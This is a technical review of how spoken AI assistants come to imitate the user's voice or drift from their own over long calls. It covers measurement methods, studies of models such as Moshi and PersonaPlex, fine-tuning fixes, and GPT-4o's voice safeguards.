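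Other formats may help, but less. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?*, describe four open models that generate text alongside their own speech but receive the user's turns only as speech. This difference gives the network another cue about whose turn it is. The models recalled what they had said better than what the user had said, so the format seems to affect how they process the two sides. The study did not test whether this format prevents imitation.

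The GPT-4o clip fits more than one version of the explanation. The sudden "No!" followed by a voice like the tester's looks much like the worked example. It could also be the start of a user turn that the model generated after missing the end of its own turn, since people do interrupt assistants by saying "No!". According to OpenAI's caption, the model continued the sentence. This slightly favours a mid-reply slip, because a new user turn would more naturally begin a new sentence, but one short clip isn't enough to tell which happened.

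Background noise could play a part in either case, and a third possibility follows from OpenAI's footnote about short, often inaudible messages. If a user's turn is only a cough or half a sentence, the user has probably not finished, and in a real recording the next voice would often be the user's again. A model that has to reply at this point may assign too much probability to the user's voice from the start. This would explain why such messages go with imitation, but the voice in the clip changed in the middle of a reply, so the message before it must have had a delayed effect if this explanation is right.

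These three possibilities predict different things:

| | Mid-reply slip | Missed end of turn | Unfinished user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user's voice begins | Within a sentence | After a complete reply | At the start of the reply |
| What the voice says | The rest of the assistant's sentence | An answer to the assistant | The rest of what the user was saying |
| What should make it more common | A stray sound in the assistant's audio | Blocking the end-of-turn token | Cutting the user off, or replacing the user's speech with noise |

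Researchers could test these predictions on an open turn-based model that receives the user's voice in full. To test for mid-reply slips, they would insert a fraction of a second of the user's voice into the assistant's past audio and generate many continuations, then repeat this with equally long clips of a stranger's voice and of noise. If the mixture explanation is right, longer insertions of the user's voice should produce more imitation, and noise should produce much less. If noise produced as much imitation, the cause would more likely be a general loss of stability than a wrong prediction about who is speaking. In separate runs, they would block the end-of-turn token or cut off the user's turn.

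Researchers could measure how likely a model is to switch to the user's voice without waiting for it to happen. As in SALMon, they could take one sentence in both the assistant's voice and the user's, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions partway through a reply. This would reveal a rise from one in a billion to one in a million, which would be almost impossible to detect by listening to calls. The test requires access to the model's probabilities for audio tokens, so only OpenAI could run it on GPT-4o.

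## How often does a model take the user's voice, and how is that measured?

Only one published test seems to have counted how often a speech model ends up sounding more like the other speaker than like itself. Kyutai ran it on Moshi in 2024 and found that this happened in 1.3% of the speech segments it checked. That figure only roughly estimates how often the model imitates the user's voice, because some of those segments are probably measurement errors and the method would miss some real imitation. OpenAI described GPT-4o's imitation only as "rare".

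### Kyutai's test of Moshi

Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They used a speaker encoder based on WavLM Large to compute an embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, then compared it with two references, the first segment from each speaker in the same conversation. They matched each segment to the more similar reference. They skipped segments that began in the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing Moshi's opening turn with itself.

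In 10,249 segments (98.7%) Moshi was closer to its own reference, and in 133 (1.3%) it was closer to the other speaker's. Défossez and colleagues also grouped the segments by start time, to see whether the voice became less reliable as a conversation went on:

| Start of segment | Segments | Closer to Moshi's own reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% |
| 25–30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% |
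| 30–35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% |
| 35–40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% |
| 40–45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% |

They concluded that Moshi's voice does not drift. The table supports this for the first 45 seconds and no further.

The two sets of figures also don't quite match. The five groups contain 10,051 segments, and their percentages imply that about 97 of these were closer to the other speaker. That leaves about 36 of the 133 among the remaining 331 segments, or 11%. Those segments must have started between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds, unless the table covers a slightly different set of recordings. The paper does not mention the discrepancy. If most of the 331 are short clips from the ends of recordings, they may have contained too little speech for the encoder to compare voices reliably. But if they come from longer conversations, the rate may have been rising after 45 seconds, where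 the table ends.

### From segments to conversations

A user would care less about the rate per segment than about the chance of hearing the failure at all during a call. Suppose that the assistant speaks 30 times in a conversation, and that each segment has the same independent 1.28% chance (133 out of 10,382) of being closer to the user's voice. The probability of at least one such segment is

1 − (1 − 0.0128)³⁰ ≈ 0.32.

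If segments were independent, about a third of conversations would include one that is closer to the user's voice. This seems far too high for a product that millions of people use, and independence is the weakest assumption behind it. A conversation of 30 segments has on average 0.38 segments that are closer to the user's voice. If no conversation ever had more than one, 38% of conversations would be affected. If they always came in runs of ten, 3.8% would be, and if the voice was wrong for the whole conversation or not at all, 1.3% would be. The estimate that assumes independence is close to the top of this range.

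Clustering is likely because a slip into the user's voice tends to sustain itself, as the previous section explained. Measurement errors would cluster too. When the second speaker sounds like Moshi, every segment in that conversation is hard to classify, and an unusual first segment distorts every later comparison. Kyutai could have settled this by reporting how many conversations the 133 segments came from.

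Encoder errors and similar voices also make the rate per segment itself too high, while other features of the test lower it. Moshi's single trained voice and separate streams should make it less prone to imitation than a turn-based model that copies a voice sample. The conversations were synthetic, so they may have contained few of the near-silent messages that OpenAI associated with some of GPT-4o's failures. Most of the segments also began long before Moshi's four-minute context filled.

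### What the nearest reference can and cannot reveal

Kyutai's method always attributes a segment to one of two people, however little it resembles either. These invented scores show how that can go wrong:

| Similarity to assistant's reference | Similarity to user's reference | Counted as | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | Assistant | The voice has not changed |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | Assistant | The voice has moved a long way towards the user's |
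| 0.15 | 0.20 | User | A third voice, or noise |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | User | Imitation |

Only the last row is clear evidence of imitation, but the third row would also count as imitation. Défossez and colleagues report which reference was closer but not the scores, so a reader can't tell how many of the 133 segments resemble each row.

The method is also poor at detecting brief imitation, because each embedding summarises a whole segment. If an assistant speaks for six seconds and uses the user's voice for half a second, the embedding will mostly reflect the other five and a half. It would probably miss a burst like the "No!" in OpenAI's clip unless the model carried on in the same voice, as GPT-4o did.

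A simple control would make the 1.3% more informative. The researchers could replace the other speaker's reference with that of a stranger from a different conversation and count again. Moshi received no audio from the stranger, so any segment closer to the stranger's voice must be an error or a coincidence. If 1.3% of segments were still closer, the test would provide no evidence of imitation. If only 0.2% were, imitation would be the obvious explanation for most of the original 133 segments.

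### Choosing a threshold

The alternative is to set a threshold and call the voice the user's only if the similarity exceeds it. Speaker verification works this way, for example when a bank checks a caller's voice. A verifier can wrongly accept a different person or wrongly reject the right one. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Researchers summarize how good a verifier is with the equal error rate, which is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal. A perfect verifier has an equal error rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

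No single similarity threshold works for every speaker encoder. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for producing synthetic dialogues, flags a speaker as inconsistent when the similarity between consecutive utterances falls below 0.9, using an older type of embedding called an x-vector. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging whether a speaker stays the same across a dialogue, used 0.4 with two newer encoders. At that threshold, ECAPA-TDNN caught 88% of dialogues in which one turn had switched to a voice of the opposite gender, but it also falsely flagged 64% of unaltered dialogues. The WavLM-based encoder falsely flagged only 8% and caught 38% of the switches. A reported similarity to the user of 0.6 therefore means little without the encoder's name and its typical scores for the same person and for different people.

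Even a good verifier produces mostly false alarms when imitation is rare enough. Suppose that an assistant imitates the user in one segment out of 10,000, and that the verifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 segments, it would catch nearly all of the 10 real cases but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Counting every alarm as imitation would overstate the rate about a hundred times. This is the main reason to doubt that Kyutai's 133 segments are mostly imitation, although its test compared two references and had no threshold.

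In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested an encoder that, like Kyutai's, was built on WavLM Large. It told different people apart almost perfectly when they read sentences in clean recordings. The researchers then split each person's recordings into two groups. A verifier should be unable to distinguish these groups, so the equal error rate should be 50%. A lower rate means the encoder is treating recordings of one person as if they came from different people. The rate was 50% with a random split, but it fell to 33% when one group contained the shorter recordings and the other the longer ones. Changing the tonal balance of one group with a simple filter lowered it to 32%, and adding white noise as loud as the speech lowered it to 10%.

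In a real call, the user speaks through a phone or laptop microphone in an ordinary room, while the assistant's voice usually sounds studio-recorded. If the assistant copied the user's voice but not the room, the difference in sound quality would lower the measured similarity and could hide the imitation. If it picked up the user's room noise but kept its own voice, the measured similarity could rise even though it hadn't copied the user's voice. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend using clips of similar length, and checking the noise level and matching the tonal balance before comparing them. Matching the tonal balance raised the equal error rate for the filtered recordings from 32% to 45%.

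### Very short clips

Verifiers are much less accurate on short clips, which is a serious problem for detecting a slip that lasts half a second. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, compared ECAPA-TDNN with a new encoder that they designed for short stretches of speech. These are the equal error rates on one English and one Chinese test set:

| Speech available | ECAPA-TDNN, English | FineSpeaker, English | ECAPA-TDNN, Chinese | FineSpeaker, Chinese |
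|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 1.0% | 0.7% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 seconds | 2.9% | 1.7% | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| 1 second | 7.4% | 3.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 18.6% | 9.1% | 30.6% | 21.0% |

*Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports an even steeper decline in accuracy for a standard system, whose error rate rose from 2.4% at three seconds to 18.4% at one second. A version designed for short clips reduced the one-second error rate to 8.3%.

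Short clips are difficult partly because they contain only a few speech sounds, so the encoder can't easily separate the speaker from the words. A single "No!" may resemble another person's "No!" more than it resembles the rest of the speaker's own sentence. For a burst this short, an embedding can at best flag the clip for someone to listen to. Two or three seconds of continuous speech in the new voice would be far better evidence, particularly in English.

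### Can an audio model do the judging?

Some AI models accept audio and answer questions about it, so researchers could ask one whether all the turns in a recording come from the same person. Lee and colleagues tested twelve such models on 606 dialogues, each in three versions. One version was unaltered. In the other two, voice-conversion software had changed one of the target speaker's five turns, either to a voice of the opposite gender or to a similar voice. The models also received a reference recording of the target speaker.

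The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 64.7%. This measure gives unaltered and altered dialogues equal weight, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Gemini detected 72% of the gender switches and 39% of the similar voices, and wrongly flagged 26% of the unaltered dialogues. The best embedding method scored 64.9%, so neither approach is reliable enough to detect a voice change by itself. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better.

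Most of the models did worse when they were also given a transcript of what the other people in the dialogue said. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection of gender switches fell from 72% to 47%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 70% to 3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models judged whether the conversation made sense instead of whether the voice matched. If an assistant finishes its own sentence in the user's voice, the transcript is still coherent, so a judge with this weakness would probably miss the switch.

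Both kinds of judge did better when they only had to choose the closest of three candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 81.5% of the time. The embedding methods were right 93% to 99% of the time when they could compare each candidate with all of the speaker's other turns. With a single reference recording, as in Kyutai's test, ECAPA-TDNN was right 91% of the time and the WavLM encoder 83%.

These results support Kyutai's decision to compare two references instead of setting a threshold. They also show that such comparisons can fail far more than 1.3% of the time when the voices are deliberately similar. Most pairs of voices in Kyutai's test were presumably easier to tell apart, but a small share of similar pairs would be enough to produce 133 errors.

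### What do listeners hear?

User-voice imitation matters because someone hears their own voice coming from the assistant. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) calls human listening tests the gold standard and notes that automatic measures often miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis. But listeners disagree with each other and make mistakes more often than one might expect.

The largest study of this is *VIPBench* by Tang and Groh (2026). They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 people, who heard pairs of recordings and said whether both came from the same speaker. The recordings averaged almost 12 seconds and included the voices of 100 public figures, as well as AI clones and blends of those voices.

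| Second recording | Listeners who heard the same speaker |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| Same speaker, different recording | 69% |
| AI clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| Different speaker | 26% |
| AI clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners judged a clone and the original speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. They made the same judgment in 31% of responses when both recordings were real and came from one person, so most of the difficulty comes from how much a voice varies between occasions rather than from the cloning. The different speakers in the study shared a gender, an age bracket and a broad accent group, which helps explain why listeners mistook them for the same person in a quarter of responses.

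One listener's opinion is therefore weak evidence, because listeners were only about 2.2 times as likely to respond "same speaker" to a clone of the right person as to a clone of someone similar (59% against 27%). To show that an assistant had taken a user's voice, researchers would need many listeners and some comparison pairs, including two real recordings of the user and a recording of a stranger of the same age, gender and accent. The evidence would be strong if about 60% of listeners matched the assistant to the user and 25% matched the stranger.

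Most of the judgments in VIPBench came from people who did not recognise the speaker. People identify familiar voices more accurately, so the forum reports described earlier, from users who said they heard their own voice in ChatGPT, are somewhat more credible than the 26% figure suggests. However, VIPBench did not test how well people recognise their own voices.

Tang and Groh also compared the listeners with eleven speech models. The best model's similarity scores accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' responses. At the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to judge that both voices were the same person's when the second voice was synthetic than when it was real. So a threshold calibrated on recordings of real people would label some assistant speech as the user's when most listeners would not.

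A sensible procedure would use an encoder to select suspicious segments and have people listen to those. One person could have heard all 133 of the segments in Kyutai's case in 45 minutes, even if each lasted 20 seconds, but Défossez and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

### Picking up an accent, pitch or pace

An assistant could also imitate part of how a user speaks while keeping its own voice. People do this to each other constantly, and researchers call it entrainment or convergence. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews evidence that people also adjust their pitch, loudness and speaking rate to machines, though they don't always. In *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) recorded groups talking to an animated alien while a hidden operator chose its scripted lines. Within a given exchange, adults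 matched each other's pitch and loudness but not the alien's.

There seems to be no published study of the opposite, a speech model converging on its user's accent, pitch or pace. This probably happens sometimes, because a model trained on recorded conversations learns to predict people who adapt to each other, and a good prediction of the next speaker's pitch or pace should take the previous speaker's into account. Some designers want assistants to converge on their users because it may make the assistants more pleasant to talk to. The evidence for that is mixed, and one experiment that Mehlman and colleagues cite found that women preferred avatars whose speech became less like their own.

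Kyutai's test could not have detected most of this. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict a voice's average pitch and timbre well from its embedding, but not its speaking rate, the length of its speech sounds or how much its pitch varied. An assistant that adopted a user's hurried rhythm would keep nearly the same embedding.

Encoders can also miss differences in accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners in their analysis found clones of the accented speakers less like the originals than clones of the standard speakers. None of the five encoders tested showed a reliable difference between the groups once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's own recordings varied. The study looked at clones that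 lose an accent, but encoders could also fail to detect when an assistant picks one up.

Pitch and pace are easy to measure directly, but a change in either does not prove imitation. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) found that GPT-4o spoke faster and at a higher pitch after a user interrupted it, and that Moshi sped up sharply while its pitch fell. An assistant might therefore seem to copy the pace of an excitable user when it is only reacting to that user's frequent interruptions.

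Research on text offers a way to deal with such coincidences. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compares how closely a model's reply mirrors the user's latest message with two baselines, the reply a person actually gave and a random message from another conversation. Speech researchers could go further and control how the user sounds. They could record one set of questions in several accents and at several pitches and speeds, play each version to the model many times, and check whether the replies differ in the same direction as the recordings. The words and timing of the questions would match across versions, so neither the topic nor an interruption could explain a difference in the replies.

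## Does the assistant's voice drift in long conversations?

The assistant's voice drifts in most of the open models that researchers have tested for long enough. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues ran four full-duplex models through simulated ten-minute conversations. The assistant's voice moved well away from its starting point in three of them and barely changed in the fourth. This appears to be the only study that follows the voices of end-to-end models for this long. The largest shifts it measured are the hardest to interpret, because the models were often no longer producing recognisable words when they occurred.

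### Ten minutes with a simulated user

The simulated user was a cascaded system that always spoke in the same voice. Each model had 90 conversations in English on everyday topics, such as home cooking or planning a day trip. The user always waited for the model to finish before speaking. If the model didn't answer within three seconds, the user rephrased the question, and after three failures in a row the software ended the session.

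The speaker encoder was ECAPA-TDNN, and the first minute of each conversation served as the reference, so the second minute is the earliest with a score. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 90 conversations contained enough speech to score:

| Minute | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.682 (67) | 0.733 (84) | 0.775 (87) | 0.816 (89) |
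| 3rd | 0.673 (65) | 0.720 (84) | 0.770 (84) | 0.811 (87) |
| 4th | 0.654 (61) | 0.698 (84) | 0.771 (83) | 0.806 (85) |
| 5th | 0.643 (58) | 0.636 (84) | 0.762 (82) | 0.804 (82) |
| 6th | 0.630 (48) | 0.556 (82) | 0.762 (78) | 0.794 (81) |
| 7th | 0.600 (49) | 0.437 (80) | 0.757 (75) | 0.775 (82) |
| 8th | 0.590 (43) | 0.327 (78) | 0.764 (65) | 0.688 (77) |
| 9th | 0.560 (11) | 0.370 (67) | 0.757 (48) | 0.569 (43) |
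| 10th | none | 0.284 (49) | 0.734 (27) | 0.234 (12) |

Moshi's similarity falls slowly from the start. PersonaPlex's falls much faster after the fourth minute, and Raon-SpeechChat's holds for seven minutes before it drops.

### How much of the fall is a change of voice?

The scores near the bottom of the table come from few conversations. The software had ended 96.7% of Moshi's sessions by the ten-minute mark. Most of Raon-SpeechChat's sessions were still running in the tenth minute, but only 12 contained the five seconds of usable speech needed for a score. The averages for early and late minutes therefore come from different sets of conversations. If the sessions with the worst voices also ended first, the table understates the drift. Kim and colleagues could have checked for this by following only the sessions that lasted, but they do not report such a check.

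The words broke down along with the voice. These models generate text alongside their speech, so the researchers could compare the intended words with a transcript of the audio. In the tenth minute, the word error rate was 97.9% for PersonaPlex and 98.7% for Raon-SpeechChat. A speaker encoder is of little use for identifying a voice when the audio is mostly babble, so the scores of 0.284 and 0.234 are better interpreted as a collapse of speech than as a change of speaker.

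The earlier minutes are more informative. By the seventh minute, PersonaPlex's similarity had fallen to 0.437 while its word error rate was still 17.6%, so most of its speech was intelligible but the voice was already far from the original. Moshi shows voice drift in intelligible speech most clearly. Its similarity fell to 0.590 by the eighth minute, and its word error rate never rose above 2.5% in that time. MiniCPM-o 4.5, by contrast, kept its voice but increasingly stopped answering, and two-thirds of its sessions ended early.

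Moshi's drift is consistent with its stability in Kyutai's 45-second test. Between the second and eighth minutes, Moshi's voice similarity fell by about 0.015 per minute. At that rate, similarity would have fallen by only about 0.01 over 45 seconds, far too little to change which of two speakers the voice resembles more.

None of this shows whether the voices moved towards the user's, because Kim and colleagues compared the assistant's voice only with itself. They could have compared it with the user's, since they had one fixed user voice and the model's audio on its own channel. They had people rate the conversations from transcripts, so there is no listening test of the voices either.

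PersonaPlex did worse with a more demanding user. In a smaller experiment with 30 sessions per model, Kim and colleagues replaced the simulated user with OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which they instructed to interrupt and to murmur agreement while the model spoke. PersonaPlex's average over the last two minutes was 0.224, compared with 0.337 with the polite user. MiniCPM-o 4.5 again held steady, at 0.735. The researchers did not score GPT-Live-1's own voice, although these recordings could have provided a first measurement of drift in a commercial assistant.

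### Voices from training hold better than copied ones

A test at NVIDIA separates drift from the general breakdown of a conversation. Balam, Bartley and colleagues (2026), in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*, describe a full-duplex system in which a language model receives the user's audio and writes text, and a speech decoder reads the text aloud. The decoder runs without a restart for the whole conversation and takes its voice from a three-second sample. The researchers tested it separately from the language model, over four consecutive turns:

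| Voice | Similarity, turn 1 | Similarity, turn 4 | Word error rate, turn 1 | Word error rate, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 0.757 | 0.685 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| In the training data | 0.785 | 0.778 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The zero-shot voices lost 0.072, about ten times as much as the voices the decoder was trained on. The voices drifted, but the words stayed clear and an automatic estimate of sound quality hardly changed. Balam and colleagues conclude that the drift comes mainly from copying an unfamiliar voice, not from running continuously. Their test was only four turns long, though, and they don't report how long the turns lasted.

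The decoder's voice drifted even though the decoder never receives the user's audio. Drift can therefore occur without imitation, so a falling similarity score is weak evidence that a model is imitating the user.

Moshi and PersonaPlex fit NVIDIA's pattern. They share an architecture, but PersonaPlex, which copies a voice sample, drifted much further than Moshi, which has one voice from training. The other two models fit less well. MiniCPM-o 4.5 was the most stable of the four even though it also received a voice sample, and Raon-SpeechChat eventually lost its original voice although it received none.

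Text-to-speech programs also drift when they read long passages, again with no user present. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) covers synthetic speech of up to about an hour and identifies gradual speaker drift, not wrong words, as the main limit. The drift was much weaker when the program continued the voice sample as if it were the beginning of the recording. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) scored long utterances in two-second pieces and found that similarity to the reference voice declined over the utterance in every system it tested. In *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026), competing systems either drifted or varied more than the new one.

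*Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) reports that one setting could raise similarity near the beginning of an utterance while increasing the risk of drift later. A team that tests voices only on short replies could therefore choose the less stable setting.

### Can software detect drift?

Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, tried to detect drift within a single utterance. Real examples are rare and hard to label, so they built 128 artificial ones, each between 9 and 40 seconds long and in one of four groups of 32:

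- one speaker throughout
- one speaker, with slight changes of speed or pitch, or added noise
- an abrupt switch to another speaker
- a cross-fade from one speaker to another, for instance between the third and sixth seconds.

Their method cuts an utterance into three segments, computes the similarity of each neighbouring pair, and gives the two numbers to a language model, which decides whether the speaker changed. They report an F1 score of 90.7% with GPT-4o, compared with 61.7% for a fixed rule that flagged drift whenever either similarity fell below 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that do drift with the share of drifting samples that are flagged.

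That baseline is weaker than it looks. Half of the samples contain drift, so a program that always answered "drift" would score 66.7%. The language model also receives only two numbers, and any sensible rule for two numbers is easy to write down. Huang and colleagues list a threshold of 0.960 beside GPT-4o's result, which suggests a simple rule with a better threshold might have done nearly as well.

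They also offer a proof that a threshold's error rate falls exponentially as the gap between same-speaker and different-speaker scores grows. But the proof assumes only that the scores have limited variance. That assumption allows occasional scores far from the average, so it can't support an exponential bound.

The method may not work on real drift. A cross-fade contains two people talking at once, unlike a drifting voice. Comparing neighbouring segments is also a poor way to find slow change. If the speaker embedding turns by 10 degrees every minute, each minute has a similarity of cos 10° = 0.98 to the one before, which looks stable, but after eight minutes the similarity to the start is cos 80° = 0.17. A monitor for long calls therefore has to keep a recording of the opening voice and compare all later speech with it.

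### Why does the voice drift?

One possible cause of drift is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts the next frame from correct earlier frames, but during a call it predicts from frames it generated itself, each slightly off. *Continuous-Token Diffusion for Speaker-Referenced TTS in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tries to reduce this bias by blanking out random parts of the history during training, so that the model learns to cope with an imperfect history.

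*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) provides direct evidence that exposure bias affects audio tokens. It studied a model that cleans up noisy recordings. The model did considerably worse when it continued from its own tokens than when it received the correct ones, and the gap was larger for acoustic tokens. Each time step needs several acoustic tokens, so there are more chances for at least one to be wrong.

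Whether such errors add up depends on what pulls the voice back. A simple model makes this clearer. Let *d* be the distance of the current frame's voice from the original, along some dimension such as pitch:

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *d*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *e* is a fresh random error of typical size σ, and *a* measures how strongly the model copies its recent speech instead of returning to the original voice. If *a* is below 1, the typical distance from the original voice levels off at σ/√(1 − *a*²), which is 2.3σ for *a* = 0.9 and 7.1σ for *a* = 0.99. If *a* is exactly 1, nothing pulls the voice back and the distance grows as σ√*t*, reaching 87σ after the 7,500 frames in ten minutes of Moshi's audio.

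The voice sample probably keeps PersonaPlex's voice steady early on. A ten-second sample is only about 4% of a full four-minute window, and it should drop out soon after the window fills. The measurements fit this timing. PersonaPlex's score fell by a total of 0.035 between the second and fourth minutes, then by between 0.06 and 0.12 in each of the next four minutes. Moshi has the same window but no voice sample, and its decline doesn't steepen at that point.

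Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this more directly. Without any retraining, they restricted the models to a fixed opening and roughly the last ten seconds of the call. For PersonaPlex, they tried two openings. These are its average similarities over the last two of ten minutes:

| What PersonaPlex could use | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The normal four-minute window | 0.337 |
| The first four frames and the last ten seconds | 0.488 |
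| The full opening, with the voice sample, and the last ten seconds | 0.648 |

Keeping the full opening helped a great deal, most likely because it contains the sample, although it also contains the written role description. Removing old conversation helped even without the sample, and it raised the score of Raon-SpeechChat, which has no sample, from 0.520 to 0.809. So the accumulated conversation seems to do harm beyond diluting the sample.

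*DiTAR+* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a text-to-speech program whose final stage received only the latest stretch of its own audio. Its voice began to drift after 15 to 18 seconds, about as quickly as in the Turkish-language complaint about Gemini. Giving the final stage a few samples of older audio as well raised average similarity on sentences of 25 to 35 seconds from 0.741 to 0.757 and made the decline towards the end gentler. PersonaPlex improved with less history rather than more, but in both cases the successful change kept some early audio, from before the drift, available to the model.

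Models also follow instructions about how to speak less closely as a conversation goes on. *Style Amnesia* (2025) describes spoken models that sounded sad in their first reply, as requested, but less so in later ones. Speaking style is separate from speaker identity, but in both cases what the model was given at the start influences it less over time.

The last possible cause is that calls run longer than the training examples. Roy and colleagues trained PersonaPlex on sequences of at most 164 seconds, and Balam and colleagues put the limit for VoiceChat at about two minutes. For most of a ten-minute call, PersonaPlex is therefore past the length of any sequence it was trained on. If this matters, longer training examples should delay the collapse, and they did when Kim and colleagues tried them.

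### Training a model on its own short conversations

Long recorded conversations suitable for training a full-duplex model are scarce. Kim and colleagues did without them by relying on each model's good behavior in the first couple of minutes. The original model acts as a teacher, and a copy of it learns to behave in a long call as the teacher does in a short one. They applied the method to every model except Moshi, because it shares PersonaPlex's architecture.

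1. The teacher talks to a simulated user for 90 to 150 seconds. The software then restarts it with a written summary of the conversation so far, and they continue. Segments in which the teacher fails to answer or gets stuck in a loop are thrown away and generated again.
2. Five segments joined together make one continuous conversation of about ten minutes. Each model got 400 of these, 360 for training and 40 for checking the result.
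3. The copy, or student, processes the whole conversation without restarts or summaries. Training adjusts it to make the same predictions as the teacher at each point. Only small added components change, amounting to about 0.1% of the main network's size.
4. In the full version, the student also has a compressed memory. It keeps the opening and the last ten seconds in full. Each older second shrinks to a single learned token, called a gist token.

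Step 3 minimises the sum of three errors. Two measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, one for the words and one for decisions such as when to start speaking. The third, which matters most for the voice, compares the internal numbers that each model passes to its audio decoder. Without this third error, PersonaPlex's similarity at the end of a 20-minute session was 0.418 instead of 0.579.

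The table gives average similarity to the first minute, for minutes 9–10 and then minutes 19–20:

| Version | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (ten minutes only) | 0.337 | 0.749 | 0.520 |
| Fine-tuned, full history | 0.531, then 0.158 | 0.782, then 0.552 | 0.768, then 0.148 |
| Fine-tuned, compressed history | 0.617, then 0.579 | 0.771, then 0.770 | 0.802, then 0.767 |
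| No fine-tuning, old history dropped | 0.648, then 0.642 | 0.773, then 0.776 | 0.809, then 0.784 |

Fine-tuning alone worked for about as long as the training conversations lasted, then failed. By the end of 20 minutes, word error rates were between 89% and nearly 100%, and the software had ended 88% of PersonaPlex's sessions and 99% of Raon-SpeechChat's. The lowest scores in that row therefore come from a handful of sessions full of unintelligible speech. This is the best evidence that the length of the training conversations matters, since training on ten-minute conversations delayed the collapse until just after ten minutes but didn't prevent it.

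With the compressed history, voices stayed fairly stable to the end. PersonaPlex lost only 4% of its sessions in 20 minutes, and its score of 0.617 at ten minutes slightly exceeds the 0.604 of its teacher's conversations. Surprisingly, the teacher didn't score higher even though it received the same voice sample again at every restart. Kim and colleagues don't explain this, but the teacher's score probably limits what the student could learn.

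The bottom row of the table shows that dropping the old history, without any training, kept the voice at least as steady as the method did in all three models. Fine-tuning has other benefits, such as more coherent answers from Raon-SpeechChat, and the compressed history is meant to let the assistant remember what the user said earlier. But the memory it preserves is limited. When the researchers told PersonaPlex a fact and asked about it after ten minutes of silence, the version with compressed history answered correctly 7% of the time, and the original never did. MiniCPM-o 4.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 46%.

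Even compressed history seems to contribute to the drift. When Kim and colleagues hid the gist tokens from the fine-tuned PersonaPlex, its similarity at 20 minutes rose from 0.579 to 0.681, the best result for that model. For a developer who cares mainly about a steady voice, the simplest option is therefore to keep the voice sample permanently in the context and discard most of the old audio. The assistant would then need another way to remember the conversation, such as the written summaries the teacher used.

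## How well do preset voices and output classifiers work?

OpenAI used three safeguards to keep GPT-4o in its assigned voice: post-training, a fixed list of voices and an output classifier. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests, but OpenAI published too little about those tests to show how often it wrongly ended conversations. The choice of voices has since grown, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not describe an equivalent check in the documentation for their current speech models.

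### Training, a voice list and a classifier

In post-training, developers give the model example conversations with an ideal reply, and training makes that reply more probable. In all of GPT-4o's audio examples, the ideal reply matched the voice sample in the system message. OpenAI also included many different user voices so that GPT-4o would work equally well with every accent. This variety should also have discouraged imitation, because a model that copied the user's voice would almost always have failed to match the sample.

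OpenAI doesn't say how much this training reduced imitation, but it does give figures for a related risk, that GPT-4o will identify a speaker by voice when asked. In test cases where the model should have refused, an early version refused 83% of the time and the released version 98%. A similar comparison for imitation would show how much was left for the classifier to catch after training.

OpenAI made GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors and allowed the model to use only those. This product rule stops a customer from uploading a recording of someone else and having the assistant speak in that person's voice. By itself, it doesn't prevent the model from slipping into other voices during a conversation, because the network can still generate them.

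A separate classifier checked GPT-4o's audio during generation. If it detected a wrong voice, it blocked the output and ended the conversation. OpenAI describes the criterion in two slightly different ways. It first says that the classifier detects voices that are not on the approved list, then that it blocks any voice other than the preset chosen for that conversation. Only the second rule would stop an assistant that switched from one preset voice to another. OpenAI probably applied that rule, since its test material included speech in the other preset voices.

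### What the scores mean

OpenAI reports the classifier's performance over a conversation:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

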